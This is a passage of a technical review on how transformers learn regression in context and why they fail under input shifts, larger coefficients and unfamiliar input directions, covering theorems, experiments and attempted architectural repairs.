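Deeper models do learn to use their extra layers when the input covariance varies between training prompts. Bordelon and colleagues rotated the covariance at random for each prompt, so that no stored matrix could undo it. The trained models performed ordinary gradient descent without a stored correction for any particular covariance, and extra layers lowered the error even with unlimited examples. When the training covariance was fixed, one layer was already enough for long prompts, so learning a more general method would not have lowered the loss.

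Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models with several linear layers generally did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They reproduced the models' predictions with a variant of gradient descent they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step. The transformation shrinks the inputs along the directions where they vary most, which evens out the variance and makes the next gradient step more effective. GD++ matched a five-layer model almost perfectly on ordinary prompts, but less well on inputs far outside the training range.

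### What changes with softmax attention

Real transformers use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average of the values in the prompt. For long prompts of Gaussian inputs centred on zero, a softmax layer's output approaches that of a linear layer, because weighting the inputs by the exponential of a score moves their mean by an amount that is linear in the query. Boursier and Boyer (2025) used this in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* to extend Zhang and colleagues' training result to a softmax layer. With long enough training prompts, the trained layer's error on the training distribution gets arbitrarily close to the optimum. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) predicts the same form of output, up to a positive factor, for the wider family of elliptical input distributions.

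The c² error also appears in this limit, because the output again depends on the covariance of the test inputs. But with larger inputs, the layer needs a longer prompt to get close to the limit. In Boursier and Boyer's bound, the gap to the limit shrinks as a power of the prompt length, with an exponent inversely proportional to the input variance, so tripling the inputs divides the exponent by nine. A softmax layer also cannot predict more than a fixed multiple of the largest label in the prompt, so on a prompt of moderate length, its error for tripled inputs may be well below the factor of nine reached in the limit.

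The same architecture learns a different rule if the training target changes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, trained a softmax layer to output the label of the example closest to the query. The training inputs were uniform on the unit sphere, and the labels could be random values of +1 and −1, unrelated to the inputs. They prove that gradient descent drives the loss to zero if each prompt has enough examples and the initial weights keep the query from attending to its own empty label.

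During training, all the relevant weights reduce to two numbers, one that multiplies the inner products between inputs and one that suppresses the query token. Both grow without limit, so the softmax puts more and more of its attention on the example whose inner product with the query is largest. When the inputs lie on a sphere, this is also the nearest example.

The trained layer keeps following this rule under distribution shift. The test inputs can have any distribution on the unit sphere, and they can depend on each other and on the labels. The labels must be bounded, and every example whose label differs from the nearest example's must be farther from the query than the nearest example, by a margin of at least some δ in squared distance. If this margin always holds, the gap between the layer's output and the nearest-neighbour prediction shrinks towards zero as training continues. Otherwise,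 the bound on this gap has an extra term proportional to the probability that the margin fails. In experiments with ordinary random starting weights, the error on test prompts with a margin of 0.1 fell faster than the training loss.

The layer still follows this rule under input shift because the rule doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed, so the layer has no training covariance to store. However, the inputs must still lie on a sphere. Otherwise, for the query (1, 0), the example (3, 3) would get nearly all the attention because it has a larger inner product with the query than (0.9, 0), which is much nearer. Robustness here means only that the layer stays close to the nearest-neighbour prediction, which is usually poor if the labels come from a linear function of 20 variables.

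### A 2026 theorem on attention under input shift

In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive an exact error formula for a softmax layer under a different kind of input shift. Their inputs are drawn from K perpendicular unit vectors, called features, and the labels are exact linear functions of the inputs with standard normal weights. Every prompt contains each feature equally often, so the query's label always appears in it, and the layer only has to find the matching example. The value matrix is fixed, the query cannot attend to itself, and gradient descent trains only the matrix that compares inputs. Training stops when the loss for each feature is at most ε/K.

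At test time, another set of K perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_K replaces the training features v₁, …, v_K. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the training features, and let v̄ = (v₁ + … + v_K)/√K be their average direction. The theorem states that the trained layer gives an example uⱼ the following attention score when the query is u_k:

sⱼ = C · [uⱼᵀVVᵀu_k − (uⱼ·v̄)(u_k·v̄)].

The constant C = log[((K − 1)/√ε) · (√(K/(2(K − 1))) − √ε)] grows as training continues to a smaller loss. The softmax turns the scores into attention shares pⱼ, each of which combines all the copies of one feature. The normalized error for the query u_k is then

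(1 − p_k)² + Σ pⱼ², summed over the features j other than k.

The first term comes from missing the correct label, and the second from mixing in the labels of other features. In the score, VVᵀ keeps only the part of a feature in the span of the training features. The second term in the brackets then removes the part along v̄.

The layer therefore fails in two cases. If the new features are all perpendicular to the training features, every score is zero and the layer averages the labels of all the features. Its normalized error is 1 − 1/K, barely better than always predicting zero. The same happens when the query equals v̄, even if the new features span the same space as the training features.

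Suppose, for example, that the training features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new features are the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The first new feature equals v̄, so a query there gets an equal mixture of both labels and an error of 1/2. A query at the second gets the same attention shares as in training, and its error doesn't increase. The softmax causes the error at the first feature. A linear attention layer that stores twice the identity would predict correctly for both sets of features, because the rotation leaves the average of xxᵀ unchanged.

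Deng and colleagues also studied further training on the new features, assuming that each new feature overlaps only with its old counterpart. This training can reduce or improve accuracy on the old features, depending on the overlaps. Experiments with BERT, a language model, showed some of the predicted patterns. After training on fiction, for example, the model's error on three of four other genres rose as the texts became less similar to the training texts. Many other theories would predict the same trend, so this result only weakly supports the formula.

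### Which conclusions carry over to full transformers

Zhang and colleagues compared their formula with GPT-2 models trained on 20-dimensional inputs. Some models were trained only on standard normal inputs, and others on inputs with the random exponential variances described above. The test prompts had exponential variances multiplied by 1, 4 or 9, which is the same as multiplying the inputs by 1, 2 or 3.

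A single linear layer depends on one stored covariance, but the GPT-2 model must adapt to the covariance of the prompt to some extent. If the linear layer were trained on standard normal inputs, its normalized error on long prompts with the unscaled exponential variances would be 3, three times that of predicting zero. The GPT-2 model had the same training inputs and succeeded on these prompts, though it failed when the variances were 4 or 9 times larger. Training on varied covariances improved its results in both of these cases, but it still did not match least squares when the variances were 9 times larger.

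The weaker conclusion therefore holds for the deep models too. They do worse when the scale of the inputs changes than when the weight vector is new, and more varied training inputs help. The benefit of depth also seems to extend to softmax models. In experiments by Bordelon and colleagues, softmax models trained with a standard optimizer did better with more layers when the covariance changed from prompt to prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues found that layers with softmax and normalization still resembled gradient descent, but less closely than linear layers did.

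The linear layer becomes more accurate with each example added to the test prompt, though its training prompts limit how accurate it can get. The GPT-2 models' errors instead rose abruptly once a test prompt had more examples than the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the position encodings, which the linear layer lacks, because training never adjusts the encoding of a position that no training prompt reaches.

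Exact scale equivariance does not carry over to full transformers either. A linear layer only multiplies the labels by numbers that depend on the inputs and adds up the results. A full transformer also passes the labels through softmax attention, normalization and small nonlinear networks, none of which has to give ten times the output for a label of 50 as for a label of 5. The theorems for the linear layer also assume an unlimited supply of training tasks, so they cannot predict what a model learns from a limited set.

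## Inputs from regions the model never saw

Garg and colleagues trained on inputs pointing in every direction, and most of their tests rearranged such inputs. Later experiments used inputs that were extremely rare in training or absent from it. Least squares handles these inputs easily, but the transformers mostly fail. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these failures.

### Moving the mean of the inputs

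Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained transformers on standard normal inputs in 10 dimensions, with standard normal weight vectors. At test time, they moved the mean of every input coordinate, in both the context and the query, from 0 to 2 (which they call a mild shift) or to 4 (a severe one).

Even the mild shift is large relative to the training distribution. It raises the average squared length of an input from 10 to 50, and the severe shift raises it to 170. A training input reaches a squared length of 50 about once in four million draws, and 170 less than once in 10³⁰ draws. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz chose such unlikely inputs because models that all fit the training distribution almost perfectly can differ only on inputs that are very unlikely under it.

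The test is fair because the Bayes predictor does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, so the correct answer to a given prompt stays the same when that distribution changes. The proof does not require the inputs to be independent. The researchers call this kind of change "covariate shift over prompts". A model that had learned the best predictor everywhere would need no adjustment. With noiseless labels, least squares has zero error from 10 examples onwards, whatever the input mean is.

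For comparison, the researchers also trained a set-based network. The same small network processes each context example, and the model averages the results. A second network turns this average into an estimate of the task, and a third combines the estimate with the query. Because of the averaging, the order of the examples can't affect the prediction.

On ordinary prompts, the set-based networks learned from the examples but were less accurate than the transformers. With the input mean at 2, the transformers' errors grew fairly smoothly, while the set-based networks' errors became erratic. With the mean at 4, neither architecture could learn from the examples. The pattern was the same with exact labels and with label noise of variance 1. The transformer is therefore more robust than a reasonable alternative, and making a network insensitive to the order of its examples is not enough to match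 it. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz measured raw squared error, so part of the increase comes from larger labels. With exact labels, always predicting zero would give an error of 10 on ordinary prompts, 50 with the mean at 2 and 170 with the mean at 4.

Moving the mean also makes the inputs very uneven. When the mean is 2, their mean square is 41 along the line from the origin to the new mean, but 1 in every perpendicular direction. The single linear layer described earlier, if trained on long prompts of standard normal inputs, would overestimate the answer along that line by a factor of 41. The deeper transformers evidently correct for some of this. The experiment does not separate the effects of longer inputs, uneven inputs and larger labels, so it can't show which makes the transformers fail.

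### Removing half of the input directions

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) split a 20-dimensional space at random into two perpendicular 10-dimensional subspaces, A and B. They projected every training input onto A, so no training input had a component in B. The weight vectors still varied in all 20 dimensions. The model was the same size as Garg and colleagues' and also trained for 500,000 steps. Training two or three times as long made no appreciable difference.

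Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on inputs from subspace A, then tested it on inputs from A, from subspace B and from the whole space. Least squares reaches zero error with 10 examples in either subspace and with 20 in the whole space. The transformer did well in A, but its error was much higher in B and in the whole space. A model trained in A with noisy labels also did poorly in B.

This result is consistent with the 2022 test in which a transformer did well on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace. That transformer had trained on all 20 directions, so its test, unlike this one, introduced no new directions.

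To see how the error develops between the two subspaces, Hill and colleagues replaced each input x with the blend

t·x_A + (1 − t)·x_B,

where x_A and x_B are the parts of x in A and B. As t fell from 1 to 0, the error grew gradually, so the model has no sharp boundary beyond which it stops working. The blends also differ in size. At t = 1/2, each input is half of an ordinary 20-dimensional input, and always predicting zero would score 5, compared with 10 at either end.

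The transformer's error did not match that of least squares run only on the familiar part of each input, the part in A, so the model was not simply ignoring the part in B. Hill and colleagues computed the error of this method by projecting the test inputs onto A and keeping the labels. The labels still contain contributions from B, which act as noise in the projected problem. With 40 examples, the method's expected squared error is about 13.4(1 − t)², or 3.4 at t = 1/2.

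The comparison is less conclusive about whether the model ignores B in some other way. A model trained on exact labels might ignore B and still differ from projected least squares, because labels with so much apparent noise are also new to it. A more direct test would project the inputs before giving them to the transformer, which would leave its predictions unchanged if it ignored B.

A result on deep linear attention suggests why a GPT-2 model might not ignore B. Bordelon and colleagues calculated how the stored weight γ for an input direction grows during training. With L layers, input variance λ and task variance ω along that direction, its growth rate is

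ωλ²(1 − λγ/L)^(2L−1).

If λ is zero, the weight stays at its starting value. Their model starts from zero, so it would ignore B. A GPT-2 model starts from random weights, so the parts of the inputs in B would reach its layers through connections that had no effect on the training loss. This could make its predictions worse than if it ignored B, although Hill and colleagues did not test this explanation.

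### Restricting the weight vectors instead

Hill and colleagues repeated the experiment with the roles reversed, letting the inputs vary in all 20 dimensions but restricting the training weight vectors to A. The results were nearly identical. The model did much worse on weight vectors from B, and its error on blends grew with the share of B.

However, the training loss favors different methods in the two experiments. If every weight vector lies in A, 10 examples can determine its 10 unknowns, whereas ordinary least squares needs 20 examples. The best predictor for this training distribution therefore uses the restriction. Models trained on subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions did use it, since their error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the subspace. All three models performed poorly on weight vectors from the full space.

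The researchers also fitted a linear function to one model's predictions on many queries to recover the weight vector it was implicitly using. The average length of this vector was 0.35 within A and 0.04 within B. A typical training weight vector has a length of about 3.1, so the ratio of the two lengths is more informative than either length alone.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* proves that a single linear layer trained on weight vectors from one r-dimensional subspace stores the projection onto that subspace, so its predictions leave out any part of a new weight vector that lies outside the subspace. If the new weight vectors lie in a subspace at an angle θ to the old one, the squared error with exact labels approaches r sin²θ as prompts get longer. At 90 degrees, this is no better than predicting zero. GPT-2 models had the same error as the linear layer when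 given enough examples. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that GPT-2 models' error also rises with the angle for nonlinear functions.

### The gap to least squares on ordinary prompts

On inputs from A, Hill and colleagues' transformer and least squares had similar errors when there were fewer examples than dimensions. With more examples than dimensions, the error of least squares was several orders of magnitude lower. Hill and colleagues take this as clear evidence that transformers do not reproduce the least-squares solution, even in distribution.

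The gap rules out exact least squares, but it makes the model look less accurate than it is. With exact labels and enough examples, the only error in least squares comes from rounding, so any approximation will look worse by many orders of magnitude. Ridge regression, a textbook method, had a similar gap in the same experiment. The 2022 model's error of 0.0006 with 40 examples is small enough for many statistical purposes.

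More layers narrow the gap only up to a point. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 64 layers on their small least-squares problems. At first, the error fell faster with each added layer than it does with each step of gradient descent. But there was little difference between 32 and 64 layers, and the best models levelled off at a squared error of about 10⁻⁸, almost a million times the error gradient descent reached.

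Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to multiplication, which gradient descent needs at every step. Two-layer transformers learned to copy values and apply linear maps with errors of about 10⁻⁸. On a task that required multiplying pairs of numbers, even eight-layer transformers had errors of about 10⁻⁶. The researchers also proved that a single-head softmax attention layer cannot compute squares exactly for all inputs.

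Training also limits accuracy. Networks built entirely from polynomial operations can represent gradient descent almost exactly, but with standard training their error stayed around 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues needed a special procedure that makes training updates less random to teach the networks individual steps of gradient descent. Applying the learned steps repeatedly brought the error down to about 10⁻¹³. A network that follows roughly the right procedure can therefore still be less accurate than least squares because of imprecise arithmetic or imperfect training.

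### A spectral signature of familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of unfamiliar inputs inside the model. They measured the vectors that the last layer passes to the readout, the linear map that produces the prediction:

1. For each of the 41 inputs in a prompt, they recorded the last layer's vector of 256 numbers. Together, these vectors form a matrix with 41 rows.
2. They applied a singular value decomposition to the matrix. This gives a list of perpendicular directions in the 256-dimensional space, called singular vectors, starting with the one along which the 41 vectors are largest overall. Each direction has a singular value that measures this size.
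3. They pooled the vectors from 20 prompts of the same kind and computed a set of reference directions in the same way.
4. For each new prompt, they compared its first direction with the first reference direction, its second with the second, and so on. They used the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when the directions are identical.

When the model trained in A received prompts from A, the first two singular values were much larger than the rest, and the first two directions hardly changed between prompts. Hill and colleagues call this pattern a spectral signature. On prompts from B or the whole space, the singular values were larger and varied more, with no steep drop after the second, and the main directions changed between prompts.

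The researchers then used the first two cosines to classify prompts. They fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to the cosines of some prompts from A and checked whether the cosines of other prompts fell inside its 95% region. On average over 20 repetitions, 94% of prompts from A fell inside, compared with 19% from B, so the test would flag most prompts from B as unfamiliar, with few false alarms. For a model trained on the whole space, the figures were 91% for A and 93% for B. The signature therefore depends on the training data, and prompts from a subspace do not disturb it if training covered that subspace.

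The two directions also matter for the prediction. They contain 98.5% of the length of the last-layer vectors in the model trained in A, and 97% in the one trained on the whole space. Removing everything else changed the predictions by a mean squared difference of 0.195 and 0.09, respectively, which is small compared with average squared labels of 10 and 20. But the change is not negligible for accuracy, since the 2022 model's squared error with 40 examples was 0.012. On prompts from A, the first two directions accounted for about 90% of the squared length of the readout vector, and the next eight for less than 1%. On prompts from B, the shares were 35% and 39%.

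Prompts whose first two directions were closer to the reference directions had lower average errors. This correlation was statistically significant, but it does not prove that the signature affects accuracy. Hill and colleagues computed it over prompts from A and B together. Prompts from A have both a clearer signature and lower errors, so combining the groups could produce a strong correlation even if the signature did not predict error within either group. Showing a causal effect would require changing the directions inside the model and measuring the effect on error. The classification result is also for a completely new subspace, so it does not show how well the detector would work on milder shifts.

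The researchers tried the same measurements on the language model Qwen3-4B, asking it to decode words in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 43% of words with a shift of 13, which is common in online text, and 10% with the rarer shift of 4. The rarer shift again produced larger singular values and less stable directions. The comparison is preliminary and the two tasks differ in difficulty for the model, so it is weak evidence that the signature detects unfamiliar tasks in general.

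### Does the failure mean that the model did not learn least squares?

The title of the paper by Hill and colleagues is correct as a statement about the function the network computes. Suppose we rotate all the inputs in a prompt from B, including the query, into A and leave the labels unchanged. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero each give the same prediction before and after the rotation. The transformer fails on the original prompt but succeeds on the rotated one, because the rotated prompt is an ordinary training prompt. The test therefore counts against all three methods as descriptions of the transformer's behavior on arbitrary inputs.

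The network had no training data about B. When every input lies in the subspace A, the label w·x depends only on the part of w in A, so ordinary least squares and projected least squares make identical predictions on every training prompt. As with other prompts that training cannot produce, the loss does not favor the right method. Even a network with a perfect least-squares routine in its later layers could fail on inputs from B if its input map scrambled the new directions.

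The test can't distinguish such a network from one that has no general routine at all. To find out, one could freeze everything except the input map and retrain that map on the whole space. If the error fell quickly to its usual level, the later layers would already contain most of what is needed.

The network may have had some data about B, because Hill and colleagues used the 2022 curriculum. If they set coordinates to zero after projecting the inputs onto A, some early inputs would have had components in B, but none in the last 94% of training would have.

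Lack of data is a good explanation for the failure in B, but it can't explain the failure when Ahuja and Lopez-Paz moved the mean. Their training inputs were normally distributed, so minimizing the training loss did in principle require the right answer everywhere. The trained model still did not extend least squares to sufficiently rare inputs. Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than the title: transformers learn an approximation to least squares that is reliable on the kinds of inputs they trained on, but may fail elsewhere even when the examples determine the answer.

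### Training on more varied inputs

If poor coverage causes these failures, more varied training inputs should help. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in an appendix to *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. They drew the training inputs from a cap on the unit sphere, which contains all points within an angle φ of a fixed pole. The cap is a hemisphere when φ is 90 degrees and the whole sphere when φ is 180 degrees. They drew the weight vectors from the entire unit sphere.

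The models began to work on inputs from outside the cap when φ reached about 105 degrees. A cap of this size covers about 78% of the sphere in 10 dimensions, the paper's standard setting. The transition was much noisier than in a similar experiment with restricted weight vectors. Goddard and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model receives the inputs directly but has to infer the weights.

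Even a narrow cap contains inputs that vary along every direction, so missing directions can't explain the failures with smaller caps. Training on one hemisphere would be enough for a model that used the problem's symmetry. Reversing the signs of both an example's input and its label leaves the least-squares fit unchanged, so every example from the unseen hemisphere is equivalent to one from the hemisphere used in training. The models apparently did not learn this equivalence until training covered part of both hemispheres.

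Goddard and colleagues also suggest that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's models failed because their training data were not diverse enough. The spherical-cap experiments do not test this directly, because the models that failed had already seen inputs in every direction, but not long input vectors or prompts whose inputs all lay far to one side.

In another experiment, Hill and colleagues multiplied all inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. The errors of a transformer trained at a single scale grew rapidly as the factor moved away from 1, while those of least squares and ridge regression hardly changed. Training on a mixture of inputs at one, two and three times the usual size substantially reduced the transformer's errors at unfamiliar scales.

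## Larger coefficients and outputs than in training

Multiplying a function's coefficients by a constant multiplies every label by the same constant and leaves the inputs unchanged. Least squares is scale equivariant, so its predictions are multiplied by that constant too. Transformers trained on small coefficients lack this property, and their errors grow quickly once the labels leave the range seen in training. Researchers in Toulouse have studied this failure in the most detail and tried to trace it to particular parts of the architecture.

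### Polynomials with coefficients up to ten times larger

Naim and Asher (2025), in *Two in context learning tasks with complex functions*, trained transformers on polynomials in one variable. They later rewrote the study with Bolte, and the 2026 version applies the two standards defined earlier, in-distribution in-context learning and the stricter distribution-independent in-context learning. For polynomials of a given degree, the stricter standard requires a small error at every query whenever the examples determine the polynomial. Examples at any two different inputs are enough to determine f(x) = ax + b.

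Naim and colleagues trained a separate 12-layer model on polynomials of each degree from 1 to 6. They drew inputs and coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1 and added no noise to the labels. At test time they kept the inputs in that range but drew the coefficients uniformly between −σ and σ, with σ up to 10. Every test prompt at scale σ is therefore a training prompt with its labels multiplied by σ. They averaged the squared error over all prompt lengths with enough examples to determine the polynomial.

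For degree 1, the average squared label is 4σ²/9, which is also the expected error of always predicting zero. The table compares the model's error with the calculated errors of two other methods. The first is scale-equivariant and as accurate as the transformer at scale 1. The second computes least squares exactly, then clips its predictions to [−2, 2], the range of labels possible in training.

| Coefficient scale | Transformer's squared error | Normalized error | Scale-equivariant method | Least squares cut off at ±2 |
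|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0.000009 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.00008 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.37 | 0.0002 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 27 | 0.65 | 0.0009 | 26 |

At scale 10, the transformer's error is about 30,000 times that of the scale-equivariant method. Exact least squares would have no error at any scale. Naim and colleagues also compared the transformer with kernel ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of similarity functions centred on the examples. With fixed settings, its predictions are linear in the labels, so its normalized error is the same at every scale. With a Gaussian kernel, kernel ridge regression would still fail the stricter standard, because its predictions approach zero far from the examples.

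Judging by the errors alone, the transformer could be finding nearly the right answer and then clipping it to the range from −2 to 2. No predictor confined to that range can have a lower error than least squares clipped at the same values, and the transformer's error is close to that minimum (last column of the table).

Higher degrees gave similar results. At scale 10, the normalized errors for all six degrees were between 0.53 and 0.68. In the 2025 version, enlarging the network from 9.5 million to 38 million parameters did not significantly improve performance.

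### Boundary values

*Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, an earlier study by the same group, introduced the idea of limits on the output, which it called boundary values. When inputs and coefficients are drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, the largest possible label is 5·5 + 5 = 30. A model trained on such functions followed f(x) = 9x fairly well until the correct answer reached 30 or −30. Beyond that its predictions stayed roughly constant, and further out they varied unpredictably within the same limits.

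The researchers conjectured that the models memorize the largest and smallest labels from training. The architecture must also affect the boundary values, because a 12-layer model had values of about ±13.7 and a 6-layer model had ±12 when both were trained on standard normal inputs and coefficients.

Later measurements are harder to explain by memorized extremes of the training labels. In the 2026 study, Naim and colleagues moved the query steadily further from zero and recorded where the predictions settled. One degree-1 model, with small nonlinear networks in place of the usual linear encoder and decoder, settled at −0.39 for large positive queries and 0.15 for large negative ones, both well inside the training range of −2 to 2. A boundary value, the level at which predictions stop changing, therefore need not be an extreme of the training labels.

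### How final normalization bounds the output

A GPT-2 model applies layer normalization to its last internal vector before the readout turns it into a prediction. Naim and colleagues prove that this step alone limits the output. Let z be the last vector, with d entries, and let μ and s² be the mean and variance of those entries. The proof has three steps:

1. Layer normalization first computes (z − μ)/√(s² + ε), where ε is a small positive constant. The squared length of the result is d·s²/(s² + ε), which is less than d.
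2. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale, from a vector γ, and adds a learned shift β. The new length is at most max|γᵢ|·√d + ‖β‖, whatever the prompt contains. With d = 256, √d is 16.
3. All possible inputs to the readout therefore lie in a fixed ball. A continuous function on a closed ball is bounded, so there is a number B that the size of the prediction never exceeds.

For a linear readout with weights u and constant c, B can be ‖u‖(16·max|γᵢ| + ‖β‖) + |c|. The proof also covers RMSNorm, a variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

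Every non-constant polynomial grows without limit, so no model with this readout can meet the distribution-independent standard over all real inputs. Naim, Bolte and Asher went further in a 2025 workshop version, attributing the lack of general predictive accuracy to inherent architectural limitations. The theorem is weaker than that in practice, because the bound B could be a million and a model could still be accurate on every prompt in the experiment, where no correct degree-1 answer exceeds 20. Within that bound, training determines how large the outputs get.

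### Models without final normalization

To test whether this limit causes the failure, Naim and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model without the final normalization. Its error was 0.000004 at scale 1, 0.025 at scale 2, 0.63 at scale 3 and 36 at scale 10. Up to scale 6, its error was slightly lower than the standard model's at some scales and slightly higher at others, and from scale 7 to scale 10 it was always higher. Removing the normalization only at test time raised the error to 434 even at scale 1, but this is weak evidence about the cause because the readout was trained on normalized vectors.

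They then tested scale equivariance directly. They multiplied all the context labels by α, left the inputs alone, and computed the ratio

r(α) = E|prediction from the scaled labels| / (α · E|prediction from the original labels|).

A scale-equivariant method has r(α) = 1. As α increased, r(α) stayed close to 1 for least squares and kernel ridge regression but fell well below 1 for both transformers, with or without the final normalization. Naim and colleagues conclude that the standard model is not merely clipping the output of a correct internal rule.

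This conclusion needs some qualification, because removing the final normalization does not remove every limit on the predictions. In a GPT-2 block, attention and the small network after it read normalized copies of the internal vectors and add their results to the originals. The labels therefore pass through normalization before they affect the query's position, and for a query between −1 and 1 their contribution is bounded however large they are. Removing the final normalization does allow unlimited predictions for very large queries, but the coefficient test does not include such queries.

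Internal normalization could also make the sizes of large labels hard to distinguish. For example, if the encoder represented a label y by the vector (y, 1) and normalization scaled this vector to length 1, the first entry would be 0.71 for a label of 1 and 0.89 for a label of 2, but 0.995 for a label of 10 and 0.999 for a label of 20. Later computations could then easily distinguish 1 from 2, but hardly 10 from 20.

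Naim and colleagues provide better evidence that the failure can occur without clipping. They trained a set-based network, similar to the one described earlier, with neither attention nor normalization. Its error was 0.00007 at scale 1, 2.3 at scale 3 and 42 at scale 10, and it did worse than the transformer. A flexible network apparently has to be built or trained to be scale equivariant, because it does not learn this from small labels alone.

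### Attention that concentrates on a few tokens

The second proposed mechanism involves the softmax. At the query's position, an attention head gives each of n tokens a score zⱼ and then a weight aⱼ proportional to exp(zⱼ). If the largest score exceeds all the others by at least Δ, each of the other tokens gets at most e^(−Δ) times the largest weight. Since the weights add up to 1,

largest weight ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)).

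A prompt with 40 examples has 81 tokens (40 inputs, 40 labels and the query). The inequality guarantees the top token only 41% of the attention when Δ = 4, but 97% when Δ = 8. At Δ = 8, the head can hardly use any other token.

Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, describe the concentration of attention as nearly complete at a gap of about 4. That is true for a sequence of five tokens, where the top-scoring token gets at least 93% of the attention, but not for long prompts. In one experiment, they trained a model to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive. When a sequence contained the number 70, nearly all the attention went to it, and the model judged the sequence all positive even though it also contained negative numbers.

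In one regression example, a model received examples of the function f(x) = x, with 100 as the first input, followed by −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42. Two examples determine the function, so the last three predictions should have been exact, but they were 2.15, 0.96 and 0.65. The error fell from 1.37 to 0.23 as the model received more ordinary examples, so the outlier disrupted the predictions, but the model still used the other examples.

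Naim and colleagues measured how concentrated attention was by the effective context size, 1/Σaⱼ², where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j. It equals the number of tokens, n, when attention is uniform and 1 when a single token gets all of it. In the first layer of the degree-1 model, the average over heads fell to about 1.8 when queries were drawn uniformly between −9 and 9. A head that gave two thirds of its attention to one token and one third to another would have this value. The gap between the two highest scores also grew. The earlier linear study had found nearly uniform attention over most of the context on ordinary prompts, but this was in a head of the last layer.

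But this measurement used larger queries with ordinary examples, not larger coefficients. In the coefficient test, the query enters the first layer exactly as in training. The concentration therefore helps explain failures on distant queries, but its role in the coefficient test is unclear.

A proof by Naim and colleagues also supports the explanation for distant queries. For a single softmax layer without normalization or position encodings, they show that the output approaches x·a + b as the query x grows. The vector a depends only on the trained weights and the prompt length, so the examples affect only b. If a final normalization follows, the x·a term dominates as x grows, and the prediction approaches a constant that doesn't depend on the examples.

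### Attempted repairs

The researchers tried many changes to the architecture and training. The table gives squared errors for degree 1. Always predicting zero would give expected errors of 0.44, 4 and 44 at the three scales.

| Change | Scale 1 | Scale 3 | Scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27 |
| Final scale γ doubled after training | 0.73 | 1.5 | 17 |
| Final scale γ fixed at 2, retrained | 0.000009 | 0.85 | 39 |
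| Attention scores divided by 5 after training | 0.01 | 0.87 | 32 |
| Attention scores divided by a constant, retrained | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 30 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 30 |
| 1.5-entmax attention | 0.000004 | 0.76 | 28 |
| CosFormer attention | 0.000007 | 0.77 | 38 |
| Nonlinear encoder and decoder | 0.00001 | 0.6 | 31 |
| Constants and slopes trained separately | 0.11 | 3.3 | 45 |
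| Training range widened to ±5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| Ridge regression built into the model | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.08 |

The standard error measured over different test functions varied by about 2 at scale 10, so the differences between 27 and 30 mean little.

Doubling γ after training roughly doubles the predictions. This ruins accuracy on ordinary prompts but cuts the error from 4.3 to 2.2 at scale 5 and by more than half at scale 7. The predictions on large labels must therefore contain useful information about the correct answer, and much of the error arises because they are too small. Retraining with γ fixed at 2 brings no benefit, as expected, since the readout can learn weights half as large, leaving the model able to represent the same functions as before.

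Retraining with flatter attention is a weak test of whether concentrated attention does harm. If the attention scores are divided by a constant, the matrices that produce them can grow during training to compensate. Flattening attention after training avoids this problem, but it made the errors worse at most scales. That result does not show that concentration is harmless, because the model's other weights were trained with the original attention pattern.

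Linear attention is a more informative test because it has no softmax to saturate, but its errors are almost the same. The one-layer linear model described earlier is exactly scale equivariant because its attention scores do not depend on the labels. In these deeper models, the labels can affect the scores, and the normalization and nonlinear networks are not scale equivariant either. Sparsemax and entmax, alternatives to softmax that can give tokens zero weight, did not help either. They are weak tests of whether less selective attention would help, because they allow attention to become even more selective.

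Naim, Bhar and colleagues also tried using different scoring functions in different heads, but this did not consistently improve results. They then replaced the exponential with (1 + b|x|)ⁿ for positive scores and its reciprocal for negative ones, where b and n are learned. With b = n = 1, scores of 8 and 0 give weights in the ratio 9 to 1, compared with about 3,000 to 1 for softmax. They report substantially better results on both the linear functions and the sequence judgments. The shape of the scoring function therefore affects performance, but the linear-attention result makes it unlikely that softmax saturation is the main cause of the coefficient failure.

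Changing the training examples did not help unless it widened their range. Naim and colleagues trained one model on constant functions and multiples of x separately, to see whether it could learn to combine them, and another on several fixed combinations of the two. Both models were already less accurate at scale 1, so their errors at larger scales can't be attributed to a failure to extrapolate alone. Longer training did not improve accuracy on ordinary prompts once it had levelled off. Changing the order in which a model was trained on polynomials of different degrees changed its errors, but it still failed at larger scales.

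The only complete success is a hybrid model with the right fitting method built in. Its transformer receives only the inputs and turns each into 16 features. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty of 0.001 then fits the labels to those features and a constant term, so multiplying the labels by any number multiplies the predictions by the same number. The hybrid is about 80 times less accurate than the ordinary transformer at scale 1 but about 340 times more accurate at scale 10. Its designers had to know in advance which kind of fit would suit the problem, which they note is often unknown in practice.

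### Why normalizing the labels is not enough

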